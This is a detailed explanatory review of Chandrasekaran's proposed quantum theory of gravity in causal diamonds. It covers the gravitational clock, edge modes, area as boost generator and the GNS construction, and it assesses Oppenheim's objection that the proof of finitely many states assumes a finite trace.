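Without shear, Ξ is zero, and the reading for a spherical corner of radius b is (1 − ε)b. For b = 300,000 kilometres and ε = 0.01, this is 297,000 kilometres, or 0.99 light-seconds. If the rays meet a burst of gravitational waves just after leaving the cap, and this raises Ξ to 0.1 for almost the whole journey, the integrand becomes e^0.1 ≈ 1.105. The reading then rises by about 10.5%, to 328,000 kilometres, although the corner is no larger. The same burst halfway out would add only 5.3%, and close to the corner it would add almost nothing. Earlier shear raises the reading more because the area keeps growing more slowly after the waves have passed.

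The rays can disagree, so the final reading is an average over all of them, in which each ray has a weight proportional to ϱ_S. Whatever the shear, this average satisfies

average reading ≥ (1 − ε) √(A/4π)

where A is the area of the corner. A short reading therefore guarantees a small corner, and Chandrasekaran later relies on this when he argues that a diamond has finitely many states.

The formulas for the clock follow exactly from Einstein's equations, but its definition is partly a choice, because one could average the rays differently or put the caps elsewhere. The clock works only while every bundle is widening. Strong enough shear can stop the growth of ϱ before the ray reaches the corner. Once ϱ stops growing, v no longer labels positions on the ray.

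### Edge modes

Diffeomorphism invariance is more limited in a region with a boundary. If the fields move while the boundary stays fixed, different events end up inside, so the change can be physical. Reisenberger stresses this point for surfaces of light rays, and Hopfmüller and Freidel warn that fixing the coordinates too early risks discarding physical variables along with redundant ones. They count a variable as physical if it appears in the symplectic form, the expression that specifies which variables pair up as positions and momenta.

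Edge modes are the extra variables that pass this test at a boundary. Chandrasekaran's edge modes record where the boundary lies in spacetime and how its local laboratory frames are oriented. Moving the fields and the boundary together is still a redundancy, but moving the boundary alone is a physical change generated by a quantity on the boundary called its surface charge. *Gravitational edge modes* (2019) traces the idea to earlier work by Tullio Regge and Claudio Teitelboim and by Steven Carlip, who spoke of "would-be-gauge" degrees of freedom.

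Edge modes also help with the problem that "the curvature at point x" has no physical meaning. From the corner, one can follow a geodesic, the straightest possible path, for a given affine distance in a direction the local frame specifies. If one carries the frame along, one can measure a particular polarisation of a gravitational wave at the end of the path. These instructions make sense in any geometry where such a path exists, even though the path differs between geometries.

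The boundary complicates the Poisson brackets, however. Brackets must satisfy the Jacobi identity,

{a, {b, c}} + {b, {c, a}} + {c, {a, b}} = 0

because commutators satisfy it automatically, and otherwise the one could not turn into the other. Reisenberger's first version of the brackets violated it. His corrected version has an imaginary part, which corresponds to a wave pulse that skims along the boundary and never enters the interior. Chandrasekaran gives an explicit formula for the part of the bracket that connects two points on a ray. For the part that comes from the ends of the ray, he gives conditions that are supposed to fix it but does not write out the result. This is the least explicit step in the classical half, and it matters because the quantum theory gets its commutators from these brackets.

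### Why area generates boosts

Three pairs of variables belong to the corner. Two pairs describe how the rays of one cone can slide sideways relative to those of the other. The third pair is an angle and an area.

A slice of space that cuts through the diamond and ends at the corner can tilt in time while its edge stays in place, like a door on its hinge. The tilt is a boost, because an observer whose "now" is the tilted slice moves relative to one whose "now" is the original slice. The size of the boost is the rapidity, a hyperbolic angle that, for slow motion, approximately equals the velocity divided by the speed of light.

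In mechanics, momentum generates shifts of position, which is another way of stating that {q, p} = 1. At the corner, the rapidity takes the place of q, and that of p goes to

K = A/(8πG)

so the area generates boosts. The area comes in through the first-order action, where the boundary part of any variation pairs B with the change in the spin connection. At the corner, one component of the connection boosts the frame in the plane perpendicular to the surface, and the component of B that multiplies it is the element of area. The sum over μ and ν counts this pair twice, which turns the 1/16πG of the action into 1/8πG.

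Carlip and Teitelboim found this relation for black hole horizons in *The Off-Shell Black Hole* (1993), and several later derivations agree with theirs. *Horizon energy as the boost boundary term in general relativity* (2012) derives it from tetrads, and Reisenberger's brackets contain a version that holds separately at every point of the surface where two sheets of light rays meet. *Hamiltonian surface charges in General Parallel Relativity* (2026) obtains the area term without assuming that the surface is spherical or that the boost is a symmetry of the spacetime. This part of the construction is therefore well established. It also suggests the entropy formula, since 2πK/ħ equals A/(4Għ).

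The Hamiltonian, which generates ordinary time evolution, also reduces to a boundary quantity. Regge and Teitelboim showed in 1974 that once the constraints are solved, the interior contributes nothing and only a surface term remains. In the diamond, this term depends on the waves between the corner and an inner cross-section of the cone. For a given step in time at the corner, the inner cross-section advances by an amount proportional to exp(Ξ(v) − Ξ(1)). If Ξ builds up from 0 to 0.1 on the way out, a cross-section near the cap advances about 9.5% less than it would without shear. Because the surface term depends on the waves, a Hamiltonian on the boundary can generate changes in them as well.

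### Joining diamonds together

A single diamond covers only part of spacetime, and its size is limited because light rays eventually meet. Reisenberger illustrates the two ways they can meet with half of a racetrack, a semicircle with a straight section attached to each end. Every point of the track sends a light ray inwards at right angles to the track. The rays from the semicircle all reach its centre at the same time. Relativists call a point where neighbouring rays converge like this a caustic. The rays from the two straight sections cross along the line midway between the sections, where each ray meets one from the opposite side of the track, not its neighbour.

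A caustic can be detected from the data on the surface because the cross-sectional area falls to zero there, but a crossing of distant rays cannot be detected this way. Reisenberger deals with crossings by treating the meeting point as two separate points in an enlarged spacetime, in which the rays never meet. For both caustics and crossings, Chandrasekaran ends the cone at a cap before the rays meet and uses another diamond for the region beyond. He builds this diamond from one event slightly before the caustic or crossing and another slightly after it, close enough together that the light rays between them cannot refocus.

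For example, light can circle a Schwarzschild black hole at one and a half times the radius of the horizon, and circular rays that leave one point in different directions all meet again on the opposite side. The first diamond stops before they meet, and the second contains the meeting point. Chandrasekaran argues that the method works even for a collision of gravitational waves in which the curvature reaches the Planck scale, provided that the new diamond is much smaller than the Planck length. Nothing in a classical theory rules out a diamond of that size, but this argument cannot establish whether one exists after quantisation.

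Where two diamonds overlap, their tetrads must agree up to a rotation or boost of the local laboratories, and their spin connections must agree under the same change. Where three overlap, going from the first laboratory to the second and then to the third must have the same effect as going directly from the first to the third. Where one diamond continues into the next at a cap, matching B and the spin connection there is enough. The cap then has the same internal geometry and bends through spacetime in the same way on both sides, so the two diamonds continue the same solution.

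A corner can also divide a slice of space into two regions. Each region has its own frame and boost charge, and the charges have opposite signs because the regions face the corner from opposite directions. Once the areas match, boosting both frames equally has no physical effect, and only the relative boost remains as a variable. *Black Hole Entropy from Entangled Quantum Reference Frames* (2026) describes the same result for a black hole, where A/(8πG) and the relative rapidity form a single pair.

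With these rules Chandrasekaran can rebuild any vacuum spacetime that is smooth and globally hyperbolic, meaning that data on one complete slice determine everything else. Standard theorems show that enough small diamonds exist, but smoothness is an assumption, and it excludes the singularity inside a black hole. He also chooses the set of diamonds separately for each solution, because different waves make the rays cross in different places. A quantum state can be a superposition of many geometries, with no single pattern of crossings to fit the diamonds around, so the quantum theory needs a way to join the diamonds without knowing the geometry in advance.

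## How does it turn this description into a quantum theory?

Chandrasekaran starts with the quantities one can measure, then turns to the possible states. In most quantum field theory, physicists instead start by choosing a vacuum, the state with no particles, and describe everything else as excitations of it. A curved spacetime may have no preferred vacuum, and there is even less basis for choosing one when the spacetime itself can be in a superposition.

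### From brackets to commutators

The first step is the standard replacement of Poisson brackets by commutators. Because the corner's area A and the relative rapidity η between the frames on its two sides form a pair, their uncertainties satisfy

Δη ΔA ≥ 4πGħ

If the rapidity is known to within 0.1, the area is uncertain by at least 126 times the square of the Planck length. If the area is known exactly, the rapidity is completely undetermined.

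Exponentials of the operators are convenient to work with. For a particle, exp(iaq̂/ħ) changes the momentum by a, and exp(−ibp̂/ħ) moves the particle a distance b. Reversing their order changes the result only by a phase of ab/ħ. Such exponentials are unitary, meaning they preserve total probability. At the corner, exp(iηÂ/(8πGħ)) is a boost by rapidity η.

### Observables as responses to a source

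Chandrasekaran defines each observable by what happens when an outside influence, called a source, couples to it. One example is the shear at a spot reached by following a ray from the corner. To couple a source to it, one multiplies the shear by an adjustable strength j and adds the resulting term, F, to the action. The state then evolves from the past cap to the future cap with the source on, and back again with it off. The net effect is a unitary operator S(F). If the source is very weak, S(F) differs from the identity by a small multiple of the shear operator, so the collection of all the S(F) contains the observables.

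Three rules determine how these operators combine:

- No source means no effect, S(0) = 1, and adding a constant c to the action only multiplies S by the phase exp(ic/ħ).
- If F acts later than G, then S(F + G) = S(F)S(G).
- Shifting the fields in the interior changes how one writes the action and the source, but not the resulting S.

The last rule contains the equations of motion. For a free particle of mass m, shifting the path q(t) by s(t) changes the action by −∫ m s q̈ dt plus a constant. Under this rule, a source equal to this change has no effect, so a source coupled to the particle's acceleration only multiplies the state by a phase. This is the quantum version of the law that a free particle does not accelerate. For the diamond, the action is that of general relativity with the constraints already solved.

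The method comes from Detlev Buchholz and Klaus Fredenhagen, who published it in 2020 for ordinary fields. They used a fixed spacetime to determine which of two sources is later. Chandrasekaran instead uses slices, and a source is later if it lies on the future side of a slice that separates the two. Because the rules don't refer to any state, he can write down the whole algebra of observables before choosing a state. But Buchholz and Fredenhagen also pointed out that such an algebra exists for a very wide range of actions, and that it describes a working theory only if it has suitable states, such as a stable state of lowest energy.

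### States at fixed corner area

Chandrasekaran builds his first states at a single value of the total corner area. A uniform boost then multiplies all of them by the same phase. The two polarisations of gravitational waves can still fluctuate, and so can the way the area is spread over the corner. He expands these data in a countable list of position-like and momentum-like pairs (q₁, p₁), (q₂, p₂) and so on, much as one decomposes a sound into harmonics, and gives every pair a Gaussian wavefunction:

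ψ(q) ∝ exp[−(q − q₀)²/(4Δq²) + ip₀(q − q₀)/ħ]

The numbers q₀ and p₀ set the classical geometry around which the state is centred, and Δq sets the size of the fluctuations. The product of all the Gaussians plays the role of a vacuum. Creation operators add excitations to it one at a time. The states with any finite number of excitations, together with their limits, form a Fock space. An excitation can combine a fluctuation in a wave's polarisation with one in the relative boost between different parts of the corner, so it isn't always a pure graviton.

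Given the canonical pairs, he derives by explicit construction that the sources generate every possible measurement at fixed area. For a chosen state of finitely many pairs, he finds a source that reverses the sign of that state and leaves all orthogonal states of those pairs unchanged. If Y is the resulting operator, then (1 − Y)/2 gives 1 on the chosen state and 0 on the orthogonal states, so measuring it tests whether the system is in the chosen state. Adding more and more pairs extends this to the whole Fock space.

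The Gaussian is a choice, and with infinitely many pairs, different widths can give Fock spaces that have no state in common. If two physicists choose widths that differ by 10% for every pair, the overlap of their wavefunctions is 0.9977 for one pair, about 0.10 for a thousand and about 10⁻¹⁰ for ten thousand. With infinitely many pairs it is zero, and adding a finite number of excitations to one vacuum does not give it any overlap with the other. Chandrasekaran allows any positive widths, and general relativity does not determine them.

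The wavefunctions also spread over all real values of each q. The classical theory excludes data for which distant light rays cross before reaching the corner, but a Gaussian gives such data a nonzero, perhaps tiny, probability.

### Letting the area change

Measuring a graviton near the corner can change the corner's area. A boost stretches or compresses the graviton's profile along the ray. One can split the corresponding operator into parts that each acquire a definite phase exp(iηk) under a boost. The part with boost frequency k changes the area by 8πGħk, which for k = 1 is about 25 times the square of the Planck length. These operators take states out of the fixed-area Fock space, so the theory needs a larger space.

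Chandrasekaran obtains it by a standard method, the Gelfand-Naimark-Segal construction, which treats the operations themselves as states. If a and b are two ways of preparing the diamond, their overlap is

⟨a|b⟩ = ω(a†b)

where a† is the adjoint of a, and ω is a rule that assigns an expectation value to every element of the algebra. Combinations with zero length count as zero, and completing what remains gives the full Hilbert space. The Gaussian determines ω only for operations that preserve the area. If b takes the diamond to a new area and a† brings it back by a different route, the combined operation may not be one that the Gaussian covers. So ω has to be extended, and he chooses an extension that is pure, meaning that it is not a statistical mixture of other states.

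Such an extension always exists, but it need not be unique. Chandrasekaran cites a 1959 paper by Richard Kadison and Isadore Singer, who also showed that a pure state on a smaller algebra can have several pure extensions to a larger one. He uses one such ω throughout, without specifying which. In a footnote, he leaves it to future work whether different choices give equivalent theories for the same range of clock readings. If they gave different numbers of states, the theory would not predict a unique entropy for a diamond. He does prove the weaker result that changing the reference action preserves all overlaps if one changes ω to match.

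The pure extension also leads to one of his main claims, that the observables form a type I factor. In an algebra of this type, one can define density matrices and count states, as in ordinary quantum mechanics. The algebra of a region in ordinary quantum field theory is normally type III, where neither is possible because the field is infinitely entangled across the region's edge. The algebras in his 2022 papers on black holes and de Sitter space were type II, an intermediate case in which one can define entropy but not count individual states. In the new paper, type I follows from a general theorem that a pure state always leads to a representation in which the algebra generates all bounded operators. The argument doesn't involve gravity, and every algebra of this kind has pure states, including those of ordinary field theory. For the full Hilbert space, the type I property therefore follows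 from his choice of state rather than from anything specific to causal diamonds.

Starting from an exactly definite area creates another difficulty. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a particle that can be anywhere on a line has no proper state with an exact position. Some representations do include such states, and researchers in loop quantum cosmology use one deliberately. In that representation, states with different exact positions are orthogonal, however close the positions are, so even the smallest movement produces a completely different state. Movement is then no longer continuous, and there is no momentum operator to generate it.

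The operations that stretch the corner face the same problem. Classically, the corner's area varies continuously, but enlarging the corner by one part in a billion would take the starting state to an orthogonal one. Chandrasekaran later argues that only discrete areas occur in a diamond of limited size, but he bases that argument on this representation. He doesn't show that his extension makes changes of area continuous where the dynamics requires it.

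### Choosing an order for the operators

The classical formulas for the metric, the clock and the Hamiltonian contain products of quantities that no longer commute. Chandrasekaran generally uses Weyl ordering, which averages over the possible orders in a fixed way. It turns qp into ½(q̂p̂ + p̂q̂), and q²p² into

¼(q̂²p̂² + 2q̂p̂²q̂ + p̂²q̂²)

This differs from q̂p̂²q̂, another reasonable version, by ħ²/2. Weyl ordering removes the ambiguity by convention, and the alternatives agree when ħ is negligible.

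He orders the operators in the gravitational clock differently, because he needs a short reading to guarantee a small corner in the quantum theory too. He chooses an order that makes the accumulated shear Ξ̂ a sum of squares of operators. Such a sum cannot be negative, so the guarantee still holds.

The squares also cause a problem because, in ordinary field theory, the square of a field at a single point is infinite. Physicists subtract the vacuum value to get a finite answer, but the result can be negative, which would remove the guarantee he needs. He therefore keeps the squares unsubtracted and argues in an appendix that the clock is still finite on enough states to be a well-defined operator. But the estimates behind this argument use a finite number of pairs or a fixed resolution, while the infinity comes from adding up ever shorter wavelengths.

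### Solving the constraints first

Oppenheim worries that the result depends on how one solves the constraints. He also expects it to disagree with the result of Paul Dirac's method, which imposes the constraints on quantum states, and he says the paper does not check whether the two agree.

A particle on a flat disc of radius R illustrates both objections. A constraint sets its angular momentum to zero, so only its distance r from the centre is physical. Dirac's method quantises motion in two dimensions and keeps the states that do not depend on the angle, which gives a lowest energy of 5.78 in units of ħ²/(2mR²). Solving the constraint first leaves a particle on a line from 0 to R, whose lowest energy is 9.87 in the same units if the wavefunction vanishes at both ends. The first energy is lower because the two-dimensional calculation produces an extra attractive term, −ħ²/(8mr²), which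 has no classical counterpart.

Weyl ordering doesn't settle which answer is right. It gives 9.87 when applied to r and its momentum but 5.78 when applied to r² and its momentum, although the two choices are equivalent classically. The two answers converge at high energies, differing by only 0.5% for the hundredth level. For gravity, one would likewise expect the disagreement to be small for large, smooth geometries and to matter most near the Planck scale.

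The paper does make a limited check, so Oppenheim's statement that it makes none needs qualifying. In an appendix, Chandrasekaran argues that, at one loop, his reduced theory agrees with the usual treatment of general relativity, which keeps the constraints inside the calculation. The extra factors from solving the constraints cancel between two parts of the formula. This check is useful, but it goes only to first order in ħ, so it would miss a term like the extra one for the particle on the disc, which is proportional to ħ². The paper has no such check at finite G, where the theory is supposed to go beyond the older methods.

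Chandrasekaran does impose one type of condition on quantum states. When he joins two regions at a corner, he keeps only the combined states that satisfy the matching rules for areas and boosts. So he solves the constraints along the light rays classically and handles the matching at the corner in Dirac's way.

### Diffeomorphism invariance

According to Oppenheim, the paper imposes diffeomorphism invariance as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms. Diffeomorphism invariance is the first of five conditions in Chandrasekaran's Appendix E. The others require that squared lengths of states are never negative, that amplitudes for separate spacetimes multiply, that time evolution is unitary and continuous, and that amplitudes are finite when the energy at the boundary is limited. Chandrasekaran proves that if a certain trace is finite, these conditions are equivalent to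 an older set for Euclidean gravity, in which time is an imaginary number. This equivalence cannot show that general relativity satisfies either set.

The appendix also checks the conditions against the Hilbert spaces built earlier in the paper, a step Oppenheim's summary leaves out. In these spaces, closing up a piece of spacetime means taking a trace. The positivity condition holds because the trace of a†a cannot be negative, and amplitudes for separate spacetimes multiply because traces do.

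Part of diffeomorphism invariance holds by construction. Two descriptions of the same geometry already count as the same classical data, so relabelling the points of spacetime changes nothing. Changing the variables on a slice between two regions introduces a unitary operator V on one side and its inverse on the other, and the two cancel.

The remaining requirement is that results do not depend on how one slices spacetime. Pushing a slice forward on its left side and then on its right should give the same final state as pushing in the opposite order. In the classical theory, the Poisson brackets of the two Hamiltonians guarantee this. After Weyl ordering, the commutator equals iħ times the bracket plus corrections that start at order ħ³, and those corrections could make the final state depend on the order of the pushes. Hilbrand Groenewold proved in 1946 that no ordering convention turns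 every Poisson bracket exactly into a commutator, so one has to calculate whether this holds for the brackets that matter here. Chandrasekaran instead assumes that suitable operators V exist and follow the classical changes of variables.

Invariance under relabelling follows from the construction, but independence of the slicing is an assumption. He uses this assumption to prove that a diamond has finitely many states, and then uses that result to verify the condition that amplitudes are finite.

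### The missing Hamiltonian

Oppenheim also points out that the paper never constructs the Hamiltonian operator, although the argument for the classical limit depends on it. Chandrasekaran has a classical Hamiltonian in terms of boundary data and a rule for turning it into an operator, but writing Ĥ for the result does not show that such an operator exists. A Hamiltonian must be self-adjoint to determine a unique evolution in time, and this is a stronger condition than having real expectation values.

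He gives an explicit formula for time evolution when the operator that drives it is bounded, meaning that its values are limited. For interactions that are polynomials in the fields, he works order by order, as in ordinary perturbation theory. The gravitational Hamiltonian fits neither case because its values have no upper limit and it depends exponentially on the accumulated shear.

For the general case he relies on the algebra. He treats the whole Hamiltonian as a source added to a simple reference action, which makes time evolution one of the operators S(F). These are unitary by definition, so he concludes that evolution is exactly unitary at finite G. That is correct within the algebra, but it doesn't determine the probabilities of particular outcomes. Those come from ω, which the Gaussian alone does not determine for evolution that changes the corner's area.

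Unitary evolution also doesn't always have a Hamiltonian. Marshall Stone proved that it has one only if states change continuously with time. Appendix E includes continuity among its conditions, but Chandrasekaran verifies it by starting from self-adjoint generators, and continuity is needed to prove that those generators exist. This is less of a problem for boosts at the corner, because their generator is the area, but for evolution in time the existence of a Hamiltonian is an assumption.

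This is not unusual in particle physics. Nobody has rigorously constructed the Hamiltonian of quantum electrodynamics in four dimensions either, but physicists trust that theory because its approximations agree with experiment. A quantum theory of gravity has no such experiments to support it, and the paper's main advantage over the older approximations is supposed to be that it does not rely on a series expansion.

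### Other quantisations on light rays

Several other physicists have built quantum theories from data on light rays, but they handled the constraints differently. Wolfgang Wieland's *Quantum geometry of the null cone* (2024) also avoids a fixed background, but only for gravitational waves whose shear follows a step-shaped profile along each ray. This restriction makes each ray a simple mechanical system. Wieland solves the focusing equation classically and imposes a remaining constraint on the quantum states. The system is simple enough that he can write down the physical states explicitly, which Chandrasekaran cannot do for general waves at finite G.

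Ciambelli, Freidel and Leigh, who also treat each ray as a separate system, keep the focusing equation as a constraint in the quantum theory. They find that its commutators have an extra term, a central charge, that is absent from the classical brackets, so no state can satisfy every part of the constraint exactly. Solving the focusing equation before quantising avoids this term, so their result is a concrete reason to suspect that the two procedures differ. They also find that the central charge, summed over all the rays, is infinite unless area comes in discrete units. According to Chandrasekaran, their classical solution reproduces how his clock depends on shear, but they treat gravitons only perturbatively.

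The work closest to his construction is Ciambelli and Klinger's *Quantization of Gravity on Null Hypersurfaces* (2026), which appeared four months earlier. They too work with two surfaces of light rays that meet at a corner. They quantise each surface separately and add operators for the corner's area, the twist of the rays there and the rate at which the rays spread. Then they impose the constraints on the quantum algebra. The bulk fields and the corner charges both generate boosts and sideways shifts of the corner, and an operator counts as physical only if the two versions act on it in the same way. Finally, they glue the surfaces together by requiring the areas and twists to match.

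In Ciambelli and Klinger's theory, pushing the corner forward along the rays leaves part of the initial data behind. They therefore represent this shift by a quantum channel, an operation that can lose information and generally cannot be undone. Chandrasekaran represents evolution from one cap to another by a unitary operator, which can always be undone. The two results are compatible because one concerns moving a corner and the other moving a cap, but they show that whether a shift can be undone depends on which part of the boundary is held fixed.

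Ciambelli and Klinger claim less than Chandrasekaran does. They work perturbatively, only where the light rays have not yet focused, and describe the result as a candidate for the algebra of a gravitational region. Chandrasekaran notes that the type of their algebra and whether it has a trace remain open questions. He settles both in his own theory by choosing a pure state.

The two constructions should describe the same region when gravitational waves are weak. One imposes the constraints after quantising and the other solves them before, so comparing their commutators for weak waves would test whether the order matters. Chandrasekaran discusses the earlier paper in a footnote but does not make this comparison.

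## Why does it say a causal diamond has finitely many states?

The Hilbert space that Chandrasekaran builds on the incoming null cone has infinitely many dimensions. To describe a diamond of limited size, he keeps only the states in which the gravitational clock reads at most some maximum, ℓ, and argues that finitely many independent states remain. The discrete areas and the density matrix behind his entropy formula both depend on this step. Limiting a system's size doesn't normally make its number of states finite. For example, a particle in a box has infinitely many states, however small the box is.

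### A case where the number stays infinite

He begins with a simpler theory in which a limit on the clock is not enough. Jackiw-Teitelboim (JT) gravity has one dimension of space and one of time. Its spacetime has the same curvature everywhere and no gravitational waves, so he adds a massless matter field. The theory also contains a field called the dilaton, whose value at a corner generates boosts, as the area does in four dimensions. A diamond's corner now consists of two points, and its size is the distance w between them. The clock reads

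u* = L [sinh(w/2L) − sinh(εw/2L)] / cosh(εw/2L)

where L is the radius of curvature. For a diamond much narrower than L, this is about (1 − ε)w/2. Only the width matters. A pulse of matter crossing a light ray lowers the dilaton at the corner and leaves the reading unchanged.

Adding more and more matter would already give infinitely many states, but Chandrasekaran's construction needs none. He keeps the matter in a single state and fixes the dilaton at both corner points. Between them the dilaton can still vary, and this variation shifts p, the momentum that pairs with the clock reading. Nothing limits p. He then writes down one state for every whole number n:

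Ψₙ(u) = h(u) exp[2πi n F(u)]

Here h is a smooth wavefunction that vanishes for readings above ℓ, and F(u) is the probability that the clock reads u or less. The states differ only in phase, so they all give the same probabilities for the clock's reading. But any two of them, Ψₙ and Ψₘ, are orthogonal, because their relative phase makes n − m full turns as F rises from 0 to 1, and the contributions to their overlap cancel. If h were constant, these would be the waves exp(2πi n u/ℓ) of a particle in a box. An observer could tell the states apart by measuring a combination of u and p whose average grows in proportion to n.

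As a rule of thumb, a quantum system has roughly one state for each patch of area 2πħ in the plane of position and momentum. Limiting only the clock reading leaves a strip of finite width and infinite length, which still contains infinitely many states.

The algebra of observables in this example is type I, the same type that Chandrasekaran obtains in four dimensions by choosing a pure state. So a type I algebra lets one count states but does not guarantee that their number is finite.

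### What shear adds

In four dimensions, shear from gravitational waves lengthens the clock reading, so a maximum reading limits both the corner's area and the radiation.

The limit on the area takes two steps. With or without shear, the reading on each ray is at least (1 − ε)ϱ_S, where ϱ_S is the square root of the corner's area per unit solid angle. The average over rays, weighted by ϱ_S, is then at least (1 − ε)A divided by the integral of ϱ_S over the sphere of directions. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality that integral is at most √(4πA), so a maximum reading of ℓ implies

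A ≤ 4πℓ² / (1 − ε)²

For ε = 0.01 and a maximum reading of 297,000 kilometres, the corner can be no larger than a sphere with a radius of 300,000 kilometres. This bound is exact in the classical theory, and Chandrasekaran's ordering of the operators in the clock preserves it in the quantum theory.

A corner smaller than the maximum leaves room for radiation. If its area is half the maximum, shear can lengthen the average reading by up to 41%. A single graviton uses up very little of this. Chandrasekaran estimates that one graviton with the longest wavelength that fits along the rays lengthens the reading by a fraction of order 1/s, where

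s = A/(4Għ)

For a corner one metre in radius, s is about 10⁷⁰.

These limits still don't make the number of states finite, for two reasons. First, the area pairs with the rapidity of a boost at the corner, and classically the rapidity can take any value. If the area could vary continuously up to its maximum, the JT construction would work again, with the area in place of the clock reading. Second, the accumulated shear depends only on how the shape of a bundle changes along its ray, so a wave pattern with very fine detail across the sphere need not lengthen the reading more than a coarse one, and there are infinitely many such patterns. In an appendix, Chandrasekaran limits the number of gravitons in a given pattern by also using the other null cone, where variation across the sphere affects how fast the rays converge. But he works only to one loop and offers the calculation as a check,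 separate from his main argument.

### Are there any states to count?

He first has to show that the limit on the clock doesn't rule out every state. He starts from the Gaussian state centred on a perfectly spherical cone. Its quantum fluctuations include gravitons, and the clock reading depends on them through an exponential. The average reading can therefore be infinite even if long readings are very unlikely.

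To get around this, he damps the wavefunction by multiplying the part with reading u by L/(L + u), where L is now an adjustable length. The average reading in the damped state is at most L/4, so the probability of a reading above ℓ is at most L/(4ℓ), or 0.25% when ℓ = 100L. If the damped state is also close to the original, most of the original state lies within the limit.

Chandrasekaran shows that the two states approach each other as L grows, at every order in ħ. At the actual value of ħ, he has only an estimate. He calculates the probability of a long delay from the classical formula, although the operators in the quantum clock do not commute. He calls this step a heuristic in a footnote, but describes the outcome as "strong evidence" in the main text. The existence of states in the diamond therefore rests on an estimate, made at a fixed resolution that leaves out waves shorter than a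 chosen length.

Those short waves are a serious concern because he does not subtract the vacuum value of the squares in the clock. A pattern with k oscillations along the rays should then lengthen the reading by a fraction of roughly k/(2s), even when it contains no gravitons. Adding these fractions from k = 1 to N gives about N²/(4s), which grows without bound as N increases, and every pattern across the sphere adds its own sum. Unless something cancels these sums, no state has a finite clock reading. The limit on the clock would then remove every state, leaving zero states rather than a positive finite number.

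### The proof by contradiction

Chandrasekaran proves that if any states survive, their number is finite. The proof compares two ways of calculating how a boost at the corner affects a pair of gravitons, one on each side of the corner.

One calculation uses a smooth spacetime. The gravitons sit at distances d on either side of the corner, measured along a light ray. He chooses d to be much longer than the Planck length, so that ordinary low-energy theory applies, and much shorter than the corner's radius, so that spacetime looks flat. The correlation between the shears at the two places is then proportional to 1/(separation)². A boost of rapidity η on the right-hand side moves that graviton from d to e^η d and multiplies its shear by e^η. The new correlation divided by the old one is

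4e^η / (1 + e^η)² = 1 − tanh²(η/2)

For η = 1, the separation grows from 2d to 3.72d, which reduces the correlation to 28.9% of its original value. The factor of e then raises it to 78.6%, so the net loss is about 21%.

The other calculation cuts the spacetime open at the corner and sums over all the states of the diamond. A boost multiplies each state by the phase exp(iηs/2π), and rotating the boost into imaginary time turns this phase into a weight of exp(−s). Each state's weight also includes a factor that favours areas close to that of the smooth spacetime.

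Now suppose that the diamond has infinitely many independent states. Their values of s all lie between zero and a maximum,

s_max = πℓ² / [Għ(1 − ε)²]

and one can divide this range into finitely many narrow bands. At least one band must then contain infinitely many of the states. If the band has a width of 0.01 in s, a boost with η = 1 gives the states in it phases that differ by at most 0.0016 radians. A phase that all the states share has no observable effect, so the boost hardly changes anything measurable within the band.

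The states outside the band could still matter. Chandrasekaran therefore sorts all the states into groups of equal size, each with at most one state from outside the band. The groups must be enormous because a state outside the band can have a far larger weight than those inside it. In the example with a radius of 300,000 kilometres, s_max is about 10⁸⁷, and the weights exp(−s) can differ by a factor of e^(10⁸⁷). With infinitely many states in the band, groups of any finite size are possible. However many groups he adds together, the boost changes the chosen graviton measurement by at most half as much as it would in empty flat space.

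On the smooth spacetime the change is more than half. Diffeomorphism invariance requires the two calculations to agree, because the result must not depend on whether one cuts the spacetime open. But the sum over states never reaches the smooth value, and he concludes from this contradiction that the number of states is finite.

He also closes a loophole. Extra gravitons near the corner could hide the boost's effect on the smooth spacetime, but they would have to be intense. Up to factors of order one, the square of the shear would have to be b²/(Bd) times its actual value, where b is the corner's radius and B is the length of light ray he examines. If B is a hundredth of b and d is a thousandth of b, this factor is 100,000.

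### Does the proof assume its conclusion?

Oppenheim objects that the proof is circular because it assumes a finite trace. The trace here is the sum of the weights of all the states. The limit on the area gives every weight a positive minimum, w_min, which is absurdly small but not zero. So

number of states ≤ trace / w_min

and a finite trace implies a finite number of states in one line, with no need for gravitons or boosts. Chandrasekaran does not list a finite trace among his premises. In his text it appears afterwards, as a consequence of the finite dimension. The objection therefore depends on whether he uses it along the way.

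He relies on the trace being finite when he compares the two calculations. The contradiction requires the sum over states to approach a definite finite number, the amplitude for the smooth diamond. He gets that number by multiplying the average value of the graviton measurement by the squared norm of the state he has prepared. The squared norm is the trace, so if there were infinitely many states, each with a weight of at least w_min, it would be infinite and the sum would have no finite number to approach.

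The rule for gluing regions together doesn't fill the gap. Earlier in the paper, Chandrasekaran proves that a sum over intermediate states converges when the process has a normalised initial state φ and a normalised final state ψ. The proof needs only the inequality

Σ |⟨ψ|i⟩⟨i|φ⟩| ≤ 1

which holds in any Hilbert space, including an infinite-dimensional one. When one closes the cut at the corner, there is no initial or final state. The sum becomes a trace, and without any weights it would be Σ⟨i|i⟩, which simply counts the states. Convergence of the first sum says nothing about the second. The calculation on the smooth spacetime doesn't help either, because it gives only the ratio of the amplitude with gravitons to the amplitude without them.

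Diffeomorphism invariance and gluing do not by themselves guarantee a finite trace. JT gravity is a counterexample from the paper itself. It is also diffeomorphism invariant, and Chandrasekaran glues its regions together in the same way, but he finds that the trace is infinite and accepts this.

He later uses similar reasoning for a spacetime with a negative cosmological constant and a reflecting boundary. He treats this spacetime as a separate system at a fixed temperature, considers it alongside a causal diamond, and measures a quantity on the diamond whose average is zero. If the separate system's thermal weights added up to infinity, the terms could be ordered to make their sum as negative as one liked, when it ought to approach zero. He concludes that the weights have a finite sum, and hence that the system has finitely many states below any given energy. But the argument doesn't depend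 on gravity in the separate system, so it would also show that a free particle on an infinite line, whose thermal weights do add up to infinity, cannot exist. The premise that these closed sums always converge is therefore an additional requirement, which ordinary quantum mechanics does not satisfy.

Oppenheim's objection is essentially correct. Chandrasekaran derives the area limit, given his ordering of the operators, and the effect of the boost at low energies. But he assumes the finite trace, and together with the area limit, that assumption is equivalent to the conclusion that the diamond has finitely many states. One could reasonably demand that a theory of quantum gravity give finite amplitudes for closed regions, but then the finite number of states would follow from that demand, and the theory would not have explained it.

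### Discrete areas

If the number of states is finite, the corner's area can take only finitely many values, since an operator on an N-dimensional space has at most N distinct eigenvalues. Chandrasekaran also argues that the area has at least two possible values. If inserting a graviton near the corner never changed the area, the phases from a boost would cancel and the correlation could not weaken. Some graviton measurement must therefore connect one allowed area to another.

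He gives no formula for the allowed areas or the gaps between them, which could be extremely small. In a footnote, he estimates that the number of states of a large Schwarzschild black hole up to a given area grows roughly as e^s, so an area range of many Planck units could contain a huge number of distinct values.

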